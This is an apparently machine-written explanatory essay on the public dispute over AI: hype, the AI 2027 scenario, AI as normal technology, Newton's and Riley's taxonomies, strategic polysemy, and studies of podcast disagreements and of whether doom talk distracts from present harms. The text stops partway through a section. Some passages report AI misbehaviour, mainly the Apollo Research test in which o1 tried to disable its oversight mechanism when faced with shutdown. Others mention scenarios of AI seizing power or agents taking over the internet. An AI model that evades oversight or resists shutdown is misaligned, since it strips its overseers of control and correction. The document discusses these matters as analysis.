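# Arguing fairly about AI: hype, criticism and dogmatic rejection

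## The dispute over AI: who takes part and how things stand

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people used to think needed a human mind, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Since the San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a loud public argument has grown over what this software can do and how fast to build more of it. Those taking part include company heads, linguists, computer scientists, journalists and the President of the United States. Advocates hold that AI is, or soon will be, highly capable and worth building. Critics hold that it is oversold, harmful or wrongly built, though they may well accept that it is capable. Each side regularly accuses the other of ignoring the evidence.

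The word critics use most often is *hype*, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract attention, money or policy support. Hype can turn out to be true. A founder who promised investors in 2023 that AI would settle famous mathematical problems within three years would have been right, even though the promise went beyond the evidence at the time.

### What a large language model is

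Most of the argument concerns one kind of AI, the large language model, which is the program behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. It is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works out a probability for every token that could come next. To train it, engineers run a passage through the calculation, compare the prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjust the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. They repeat this over what *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) calls "approximately one internet's worth of text". To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Further training in following instructions and keeping to the company's rules turns the program into a chatbot. If engineers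 also let it use a web browser or a code editor and work through a task in many steps, they call it an agent.

Nobody in the dispute seriously contests that description, but they disagree about what it implies. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the paper that called such models "stochastic parrots". In a review of her later book for The Conversation, republished by Scroll.in, Luke Munn explains the idea with a nursery rhyme: after processing millions of websites, a model can supply "the moon" after "the cow jumped over". Kokotajlo and colleagues start from the same procedure but conclude that in learning to predict text that well, a program develops internal machinery that encodes a vast amount of knowledge. A program can finish a nursery rhyme from memory, but to predict the next line of a correct proof that nobody has written yet, it has to do something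 that finds proofs. Saying that a program only predicts the next word therefore describes its output accurately but doesn't explain how it produces that output.

### Four positions

*AI 2027* is a forecast in the form of a story, and the best-known statement of the view that superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task, is near and dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and his team wrote the scenario by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. An invented company, OpenBrain, concentrates on models that are good at AI research and uses them to build better ones, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. According to *Our first project*, the AI Futures Project's own summary, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, and an "intelligence explosion" follows late that year.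 The story then forks, with AI seizing power in one branch and a sort of utopia in the other. In their introduction, the team insisted that "it is not just hype" and admitted that much of it was guesswork. By the team's own count in August 2026, the world has moved roughly 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The group's proposal came out in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a deal among the major powers, with the United States and China agreeing to a "verified slowdown". AI companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a model learns in training.

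Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, two computer scientists happened to publish the main alternative to it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and normal. They argue that new capabilities take a long time to have effects. After a lab trains a better model, a company has to turn it into a usable product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt, which may take longest. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also note that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

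The pair therefore forecast that "impacts will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They complain that readers who embraced the essay because a new model had disappointed them have misunderstood it, and an impressive new model is no evidence against it either. That would make the view suspiciously hard to refute, but they grant that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. In his conference address *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he adds that he is not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement.

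Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, a former Google employee, call AI a con. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats "artificial intelligence" as mainly a marketing term, one that "sells the tech as more than it is", as Bender said on a podcast reported by GeekWire. Their *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* traces the problem to the birth of the field, when the mathematician John McCarthy chose a name for a 1956 workshop that would keep out Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Bender and Hanna ask of any AI system who gains from it, who suffers, and what those who suffer can do. They point to harm already under way in worse jobs, surveillance of marginalised groups, and pollution. They see "boosters" and "doomers" as alike, since both credit the technology with enormous powers and so help the companies stay in charge of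 it.

Their advice includes mocking firms that use AI and "strategic refusal", a phrase quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* (2025). Munn admires the book but thinks that disputing the machine's intelligence is "a losing move", because plenty of managers will accept a simulation of thinking. He also notes that a well-paid coder can refuse AI far more easily than a gig worker.

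On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the AI industry to hold back its most advanced models so that safety research could catch up. According to Huxiu's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary, he warned that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both agreed with him. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and made the clearest case for building faster. According to 정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"*, a Korean report from a San Francisco conference, Huang argued that safety is an engineering problem and that speed does not come at its expense. He said companies can manage the risks with good enough testing, and should not release a product if they cannot show that it is safe. In his view the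 market already enforces this, so no new laws are needed.

Huang puts the chance of an AI doomsday at "0%", Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. But he also wants outside auditors, according to Dina (2026) in *'Don't ship the product'*, and a caricature of his position would leave that out. President Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage at another event to take his side, and said that an American slowdown would please China most.

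### Why they do not fit on one line

These people are hard to rank from "for" to "against" AI. Huang, like Bender and Hanna, rejects fears of machine takeover. He calls them a "distraction" in Ruberry (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, while Bender and Hanna think talk of doom draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. All three would dismiss Kokotajlo's view of takeover, but he agrees with Bender and Hanna that companies should account for themselves to outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor reject superintelligence as a guide to policy, yet their expectations about AI and jobs are at the more aggressive end of what economists predict. They say that only people inside the Silicon Valley bubble could take them for sceptics.

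People with similar views of the danger can also disagree about how fast to develop AI. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues against Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Alexander opposes "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that staff who think their AI company is reckless should quit and publicly explain why. According to Buterin, Alexander wants to keep open the option of careful companies building the dangerous systems first, with as large a lead as possible, and using that lead to make them safe. Buterin objects that this amounts in practice to an openly nationalistic race.

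Others take more unusual positions. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, accepts a moderate risk of human extinction but opposes a pause, arguing that investment would dry up and that never building superintelligence would be worse. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, favours restraint because he wants AI to go fast: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Amodei himself says that pacing does not mean stopping, since people have so far gained only 5 to 10 percent of the value available from AI.

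Taking a middle position also works badly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that a compromise with *AI 2027* will probably contradict itself, because the two views make different causal assumptions. Alexander thinks the disagreement depends on recursive self-improvement, in which a machine improves its own design, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mention it. They reply that it does not remove the obstacles they care about, which lie outside the machine, in regulation and in the way organisations work. This fits a little awkwardly with their admission that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Averaging the two forecasts does not answer whether the obstacles outside the machine will hold.

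### Newton's two camps and Riley's objection

In December 2024, after a conference in Berkeley, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided critics of AI into two groups in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an essay for his newsletter Platformer. He thought that people who build or study AI tend to believe it is "real and dangerous", while critics on the outside believe it is "fake and sucks". The outside critics hold that language models cannot reach superintelligence because they only predict, and that making them bigger has begun to bring smaller gains. They consider these limits permanent and conclude that Silicon Valley will probably never earn its money back. Newton put himself in the "real and dangerous" group. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and a file he keeps of surprising uses, including the reproduction of a paralysed patient's lost voice. He complained that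 the other group focuses on what AI does badly while engineers extend what it can do at its best. He feared that people who expect the AI industry to collapse will not prepare for the harm it does if it succeeds.

Newton's main example was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, but Marcus did not fit the division neatly. Newton added that Marcus does not say that AI is fake and sucks, "exactly". Marcus had told him that AI would definitely improve, and doubted only that more data and computing power would be enough. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus complained that Newton never engaged deeply with his arguments about the limits of language models.

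Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education and counts himself a sceptic, told Newton in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) that he had misjudged both who the sceptics are and what they think. Riley sorted the other sceptics into groups. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who found himself in one of them, counted at least nine. For each group, Riley asked whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks. According to Riley, cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell do not, and many of them think human-level AI is achievable, though probably not by enlarging language models alone. Teachers do not either, and Riley points out that if AI were fake, nobody would have to worry about pupils using it to avoid thinking.

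Riley's description of the people in the dispute is clearly better than Newton's. Newton cited nobody who held the view he attacked. Bender and Hanna come nearest, but according to Munn, they object that AI can upend journalism or healthcare even where it does not work as its sellers promise. Newton's labels also combine a claim about ability with a claim about harm, which leaves no place for someone like Huang, who thinks AI is real and safe, or for Narayanan and Kapoor.

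Events in the two years since have favoured Newton on substance, because progress did not stall. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he judges whether a sceptic is *responsible* by whether they face up to rapid progress. He also says that none of the sceptics' arguments, including his own, is decisive. Still, a person can be wrong about when progress will stall without believing that AI is fake, so the further charge of "denialism" must be tested separately.

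### Where AI stands in December 2026

Williams collects much of the evidence for rapid progress. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Earlier that year an AI system produced a computer-checked proof that solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. AI has also found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures certain software tasks by how long they take skilled people. The length of task the best models can complete has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024. METR also found that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier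 rate since October 2025, probably in large part because AI now helps build AI.

The METR figures also show a problem with reliability, because they record the length of task at which a model succeeds only half the time. A user who cannot check the work gains little from a model at that length. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found a speedup factor of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR itself thought this too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to join the study. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put the factor at about 4 on average. Kokotajlo estimates 2 and suspects the staff of overestimating. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and so has not fully taken over any job that existed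 in 2022.

Alignment, the work of getting a model to do what its makers intend, is also unfinished. In late 2024 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's model o1. According to OpenAI's own report, which Newton quotes, o1 tried to disable its oversight mechanism in 5% of cases when the testers gave it signs that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. Newton noted that the test gave o1 wide freedom to misbehave, and the model is long out of date. But in August 2026 Brendan Halstead, one of Kokotajlo's colleagues, still judged that alignment and reasoning problems had reduced the help programmers get from AI, and thought they might become the main limit on that help. In September Amodei, whose company sells some of the strongest models in the world, pleaded for time for safety research to catch up.

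### What a fair argument should achieve

Both sets of facts are true, but it is easy to present either as the whole story. *Calibration*, the match between how confident someone is and how often they turn out to be right, helps guard against this. If a forecaster calls a hundred things 70% likely, about seventy of them should happen. Huang's 0% leaves no room for error. Critics can be just as categorical. Munn sums up Bender and Hanna's answer to whether computers are about to outdo people at everything as "definitely not". Arguing from the risks of never building superintelligence, wolajacy writes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Buterin marks his post "medium confidence in all of this", which is less striking but easier to defend.

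Understanding the dispute also requires the idea of the *burden of proof*, the duty to supply evidence before others have to accept a claim or adopt a policy. The prosecution carries it in a criminal court, but people arguing over AI have not agreed who does. Huang would leave a company to satisfy itself, perhaps with auditors, before it releases a product. Bender and Hanna want the industry to explain itself before anybody has to adapt to what it sells. People can trade evidence about AI's abilities for hours without noticing that they are divided over who has to supply it.

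A fair argument will not make these people agree, but it should leave each of them about as confident as the evidence warrants and able to explain what the other side's view rests on. Narayanan and Kapoor have made some progress toward this with the *AI 2027* team. They have debated Kokotajlo in moderated conversations, begun a joint statement of what both camps accept, and helped look for indicators that could show which of them is right. When Alexander published a long rebuttal, they declined to answer it point by point because they disagreed with him about which questions were decisive. Identifying that disagreement helped both sides see which questions to examine, though it settled nothing about AI.

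## Working out what is being claimed

Alexander could argue with Narayanan and Kapoor about which questions were decisive because all three had set out their reasoning at length. Most people who make a statement about AI leave their reasoning out. "AI is inevitable" and "AI is a con" each combine several assertions, including predictions that nobody can check yet and value judgements that no measurement would settle. Anyone who wants to argue about either statement has to separate these assertions first, but because both sound like statements of fact, it is easy to spend an hour finding evidence for or against them instead.

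### Inevitability and urgency

A *frame*, in sociology, is a ready-made pattern that people use to make sense of something new. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans looked for the frames people use for AI by analysing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewing 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023. The arguments they found were mostly about whether engineers design a system's abilities or the abilities emerge as computing power grows, whether AI is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether to speed it up or slow it down. They warn that anyone with a more complicated position will struggle to be understood, because listeners fall back on a frame they already have.

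The most ambitious way advocates frame AI is as inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two political scientists at Georgetown University, traces this framing to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. Vinge argued in 1983 that machines would carry humanity past a point of no return, the "Singularity". He thought people could be surer of this event than of the technical steps leading to it, which he called "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a mechanism. Any single technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he argues that each new technology builds on the previous one and climbs more steeply, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He extends this exponential curve from the Big Bang to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. By 2021 Sam Altman was describing the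 future as "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable".

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and they divide each camp by how sure its members are. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, are certain of the transformation, while weak ones think it likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, expects it provided that present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Weak skeptics also make forecasts but predict a different growth curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that anything that grows under competition eventually flattens out. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict so far ahead.

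The scheme helps because "inevitable" combines a forecast with the speaker's confidence in it. A listener can accept that AI will probably transform society and still reject "inevitable". Skeptics' curves can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted a curve to internet use and expected use to settle at around 72% of people, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who says transformative AI is coming has to take a position on three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up or run into more and more bottlenecks. They think science cannot prove an answer to any of them. That now looks too strong for the third question. They cite a finding that research productivity across the economy may be halving about every thirteen years. More recently, METR found that AI is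 probably speeding up its own improvement. This finding covers only a few years and mainly software, so it cannot confirm Kurzweil's curve of accelerating progress, but it is evidence on a question that Fisher and Severini treated as philosophical.

The case for building advanced AI quickly usually rests on the claim that it is inevitable. If somebody is going to build it anyway, the argument goes, it had better be us. Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first. Fisher and Severini point out that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. It therefore helps to ask whether someone who says "inevitable" means that nobody could stop it or that nobody will. If they mean that nobody will, they are forecasting how governments and companies will behave, and that behaviour can change.

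### Words with two meanings

When OpenAI released models that "think" before answering, it used an everyday word to mean that the program writes intermediate text first. Linguists call a word with several related meanings *polysemous*, and they do not regard this as a fault, because ordinary speech depends on it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines a special case, *strategic polysemy*, in which a speaker benefits from a word's rich everyday meaning but can fall back on a narrow technical one when somebody objects.

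Some terms used in AI have a different meaning elsewhere. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, but a language model that "hallucinates" perceives nothing and has produced false text by the same process that produces its true text. "Alignment" suggests harmony between a machine and human values, though in practice engineers usually work towards a measurable stand-in, such as the answers that human raters prefer. An "agent" in philosophy has intentions and may bear moral responsibility, while in software it is a loop in which a model generates text, a program runs any commands in the text, and the model generates more, until some condition stops it. The paper that made "chain of thought" popular left open whether the neural network was "actually 'reasoning'", but its title said that the method elicits reasoning, without quotation marks around the word.

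LaCroix and colleagues call the practice *glosslighting*, from "glossary" and "gaslighting". The complaint dates back to at least the 1970s, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named a piece of code UNDERSTAND. He suggested they call it something like G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood.

McDermott's trick still works in conversation. For example, "The agent decided to delete the files" becomes "the model's output contained a delete command, and the software ran it". The second version prompts the question of who gave the software permission to run such commands, which "decided" makes easy to miss. But the plainer wording does not make the achievement any smaller. If a program writes a hundred pages of intermediate text and ends with a correct proof of a famous conjecture, "reasoning" may mislead people about how it found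 the proof, but it describes the result rather well. LaCroix and colleagues go too far when they treat "agentic AI" as mainly a new label for old loops. With stronger models inside them, those loops now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours.

Their own vocabulary also has two meanings, presumably by accident. Most people would take "strategic" to mean that somebody planned it, and "glosslighting" recalls gaslighting, a form of abuse. LaCroix and colleagues explain that the terms require no intention to deceive, only effects that a speaker could have foreseen. That definition is reasonable, but a reader who meets the terms in a headline will take them as an accusation of plotting, and anyone using them can fall back on the technical sense if challenged.

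### The con, the parrot and the thief

Critics also compress several claims into one phrase. People who call AI a con, as Bender and Hanna do, assert both that the product is not what its sellers say it is and that the sellers know this. Each claim needs its own evidence. A hospital's disappointing trial of a chatbot would show that it does not work there, but the salesman may have believed his own claims about it.

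The meaning of "parrot" can shift in much the same way as that of "thinks". In Bender's narrow sense, a parrot is a program that has no access to what its words mean. In the everyday sense, a parrot can only repeat what it has heard. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams cites, rules out the everyday sense, since nobody had written that proof before, but it does not settle whether the program understood anything. A critic who calls a model a parrot to suggest that it can do nothing new, and then says when challenged that the term was only about meaning, is switching between senses just as the company that says "thinks" does.

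"Theft" is harder, because its legal and moral senses are both serious. Companies trained their models on books and pictures without asking the people who made them. Courts are still deciding whether that breaks copyright law. Anthropic agreed to a record copyright settlement in 2025, and class actions against OpenAI and Microsoft continue. Many artists would call it theft whatever the courts decide, and a ruling would not refute that moral claim. Anyone responding to the charge needs to know whether it is legal or moral.

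Critics can also accept a company's inflated claims and present them as dangers. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* for this. The seller says the product will transform everything and the critic says it will do so for the worse, but neither has checked whether it works. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to talk of AI doom. In a 2024 essay, summarised in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel added that academics who denounce technology's harms tend to study the latest hyped invention, even when few people use it and a less exciting technology is already hurting people.

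Suspecting criti-hype is useful, but the label only applies if the seller's claims are inflated. Somebody who warned in 2023 that language models would find dangerous holes in widely used software was repeating an industry boast, but the warning was correct, and the models have since found thousands of them. A reader who notices that a critic and a company agree still has to check whether their shared claim is true.

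### Protest against "AI"

Luccioni and LaCroix's *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) takes Vinsel's worry much further. In Montréal, activists vandalised the AI research institute Mila and wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Posters at protests elsewhere show killer robots, surveillance cameras or figures on the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that we cannot tell from the word "AI" what exactly these people oppose. Speakers use it for particular programs, for data centres and for machines that do not exist. There are no agreed criteria for what counts as AI, and the things people call AI may have no common nature.

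They argue, roughly, that because there is no single thing called AI, a person who denounces "AI" tends to picture one, usually a machine that acts on its own. That picture leaves out the managers and investors who made the decisions. It also matches what companies like to suggest about their products, because a machine that might escape human control must be very powerful and therefore worth a great deal of money, so they conclude that the protest helps to advertise the product.

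They compare this with a *moral panic*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for what happens when newspapers and officials exaggerate a small incident until some marginal group looks like a threat to society. They say the AI panic is inverted, because the heads of the laboratories raise the alarm themselves, and the alarm is about an imaginary version of their own software.

In a 2026 interview Jensen Huang said that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, and that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate modelling or monitoring wildlife are mostly predictive ones, far smaller than the language models that data centres are being built to run. By calling both "AI", Huang sets the benefits of the small programs against the fuel burned to run the large ones. A listener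 would notice this only by asking which AI he meant.

The claim that protest strengthens the companies is much weaker, because Luccioni and LaCroix do not measure it. Several of the facts they report are evidence against it. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have all temporarily halted data centre construction, which companies do not want, amid pushback from residents and strain on local grids. The protesters may have succeeded because a data centre is a specific thing in a specific place. That would fit Luccioni and LaCroix's advice to be specific better than it fits their theory of panic.

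Calling a fear a panic also assumes that it exceeds the danger, which people who warn of catastrophe deny. Some of the warnings come from people who are not selling AI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, left Google in the same month that he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

Luccioni and LaCroix want people to name the system they are talking about. A large language model and a small, efficient program can both look for breast cancer in medical images, but they differ enormously in price and energy use, so "AI can detect cancer" is of little help to a hospital deciding what to buy. Laws also benefit from being specific. Canada's proposed AI act failed partly because it was meant to govern "high impact systems" but did not define them, whereas Britain has a law aimed at models that generate child sexual abuse material.

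### Five kinds of premise

Once the system is named, sorting the reasons behind a claim helps show what somebody is asserting about it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses five kinds of reason. A factual premise is about how things are or were, a forecast is about how they will be, and a causal premise is about one thing causing or preventing another. A definition sets what counts as what, and an evaluative premise calls something good or bad.

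A teacher who thinks schools should keep chatbots out of essay writing probably believes that pupils already use them (a fact), that pupils who hand over the writing learn less (a cause), and that learning to write is worth the trouble even if a machine does it better (a value). She may also count any chatbot help as cheating (a definition). A parent who disagrees might accept all of that but expect employers to demand fluency with chatbots in ten years' time, a forecast the teacher has never considered. They could argue about cheating without ever discussing the forecast behind their disagreement.

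Sorting claims matters because different kinds call for different responses. People can look up facts and test causal claims. They can put a date on a forecast and wait to see whether it comes true. If two people define a word differently, one can restate the claim using the other's definition. Disagreements over values need persuasion or bargaining, and more data will not help much.

Speakers also leave premises out. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argues that permanently controlling a superintelligent machine is like building a perpetual motion machine, because control would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. His argument depends on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Koçak and colleagues supply such missing steps by assuming that a speaker means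 to be coherent and asking what else the speaker would have to believe.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak and colleagues applied this to the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of two- or three-hour interviews, many of them with people who build or study AI. They covered episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two that were unavailable. This was too much talk to mark up by hand, so they used language models. DeepSeek and Claude separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, pulled out the conclusions, and listed the premises for each conclusion by kind. GPT-4.1 then compared their work and made the final decision.

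Of the resulting 1,943 conclusions, 76.0% rested on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left unstated about a third of their causal premises, 39.7% of their definitions and 42.5% of their value judgements. Listeners are less likely to share these kinds of premises, or at least less able to look them up.

The models then compared the conclusions of guests who had never met. On human extinction, jobs and human relationships, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and judged whether one person could hold both. The conclusions conflicted in 82.0% of the pairs on extinction and 36.9% on jobs. On relationships, where the argument is largely about AI companions, only 25.7% of the pairs conflicted, so most of the supposed opponents were not contradicting each other.

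For the pairs that did conflict, the models looked for the clashing premises and separated *root* disagreements from those that would disappear once a root was resolved. Koçak and colleagues compared the share of disagreements that involved each kind of premise with that kind's share of all the premises the two speakers used. If people disagreed at random, the two shares would be about equal.

| Kind of premise | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
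|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%), counting all disagreements |

*Share of root disagreements, with the share of all premises in brackets, from Koçak and colleagues.*

On extinction, people disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and on jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. They cited many facts but seldom disagreed about them. On AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were about values, and both values and definitions were disputed more often than their share of the premises would predict. But there were only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on that subject, and neither excess is statistically significant.

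Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told Fridman that people exaggerate the danger of catastrophe. He argued that a manipulative AI will have to get past its target's own AI assistant (a forecast), which will block it as a spam filter blocks junk mail (a causal claim). He added that new technologies have always met with countermeasures (a factual claim), and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead (a causal claim). LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do at present. They disagree about whether its abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy answers LeCun's point about countermeasures by arguing that extinction allows no second try.

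Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate some jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without government help, and evidence could narrow that disagreement. They also disagree about how much is owed to people hurt by a change that is good on average, which is a question of values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, says that conversation with an AI measurably reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measurements but thinks real human company is better, so more data on loneliness would not settle their disagreement.

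There are good reasons to be cautious about the percentages. The guests on one podcast are mostly well-informed, technically minded people chosen by one host, so it may not be surprising that they seldom dispute facts. An argument in a family WhatsApp group might look very different. People also do not always give their real reasons, and Koçak and colleagues say they analysed only expressed reasoning. The 76% depends on language models judging what a speaker must have been assuming. Two doctoral students checked the arguments extracted from thirty guests' summaries and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation, after a poorer result with an earlier version. But the models had also written those summaries, and the students checked only the extraction. For the later step, in which the models classified disagreements as causal or evaluative, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed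 with each other.

The broad finding is still believable. Koçak and colleagues point out that a separate project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also traced the disagreement over AI risk mainly to differing forecasts and models of cause and effect. If that is right, Fisher and Severini were too quick to treat the debate as philosophical. Much of it is about things that people will be able to check, though in some cases not soon.

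### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

This kind of sorting makes it easier to judge the popular claim that talk of an AI doomsday distracts from present risks. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which the article *Big bang, low bar* discusses alongside similar complaints in the *Washington Post*. Luccioni and LaCroix made the same point in 2026, writing that debate about machines that might wipe out humanity pushes aside questions about who owns data and who gains from the technology.

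An editor who writes that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms is mainly making a causal claim, that such talk reduces attention to those harms. Attention could mean what the public worries about, what newspapers print, what foundations fund, or what legislators have time for. The editor may also mean that extinction is unlikely, which is a forecast, or that present victims matter more, which is a value judgment.

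Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first of these. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, used 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, 4,800 Americans. A control group saw no headlines. Every other participant saw five, with their opening lines, about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years,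 and how significant they would be.

Headlines about catastrophe did make people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12 rise was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

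One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction. An attempt to reproduce this in the larger third experiment showed a rise of 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Across all the groups, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and thought those harms more likely.

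Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes carefully says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* is less careful. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people fear catastrophe, and reports that Hoes checked the claim of distraction and it "simply is not true".

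The experiments do not show that much. The control group read nothing about AI, so the experiments did not test what happens when a headline about extinction replaces a story about a biased hiring program, as it might in a newspaper. Reading five headlines in one survey is also very different from reading years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi did not set out to measure what editors print or how legislators spend their time.

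Other evidence makes it look even less likely that talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's other risks, because the public seems to take little interest in extinction. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction performed worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children performed best. They also found that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low through several highly publicised warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public against AI's risks, including extinction, so they had no obvious reason to welcome these results.

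So a critic who says that talk of AI doom makes ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs is probably wrong. If the critic means that it takes up regulators' time or researchers' money, these studies don't test that claim, and the critic still needs to provide evidence for it.

### Taking "AI is overhyped" apart

A columnist who writes that AI is overhyped may be making any of at least five different claims.

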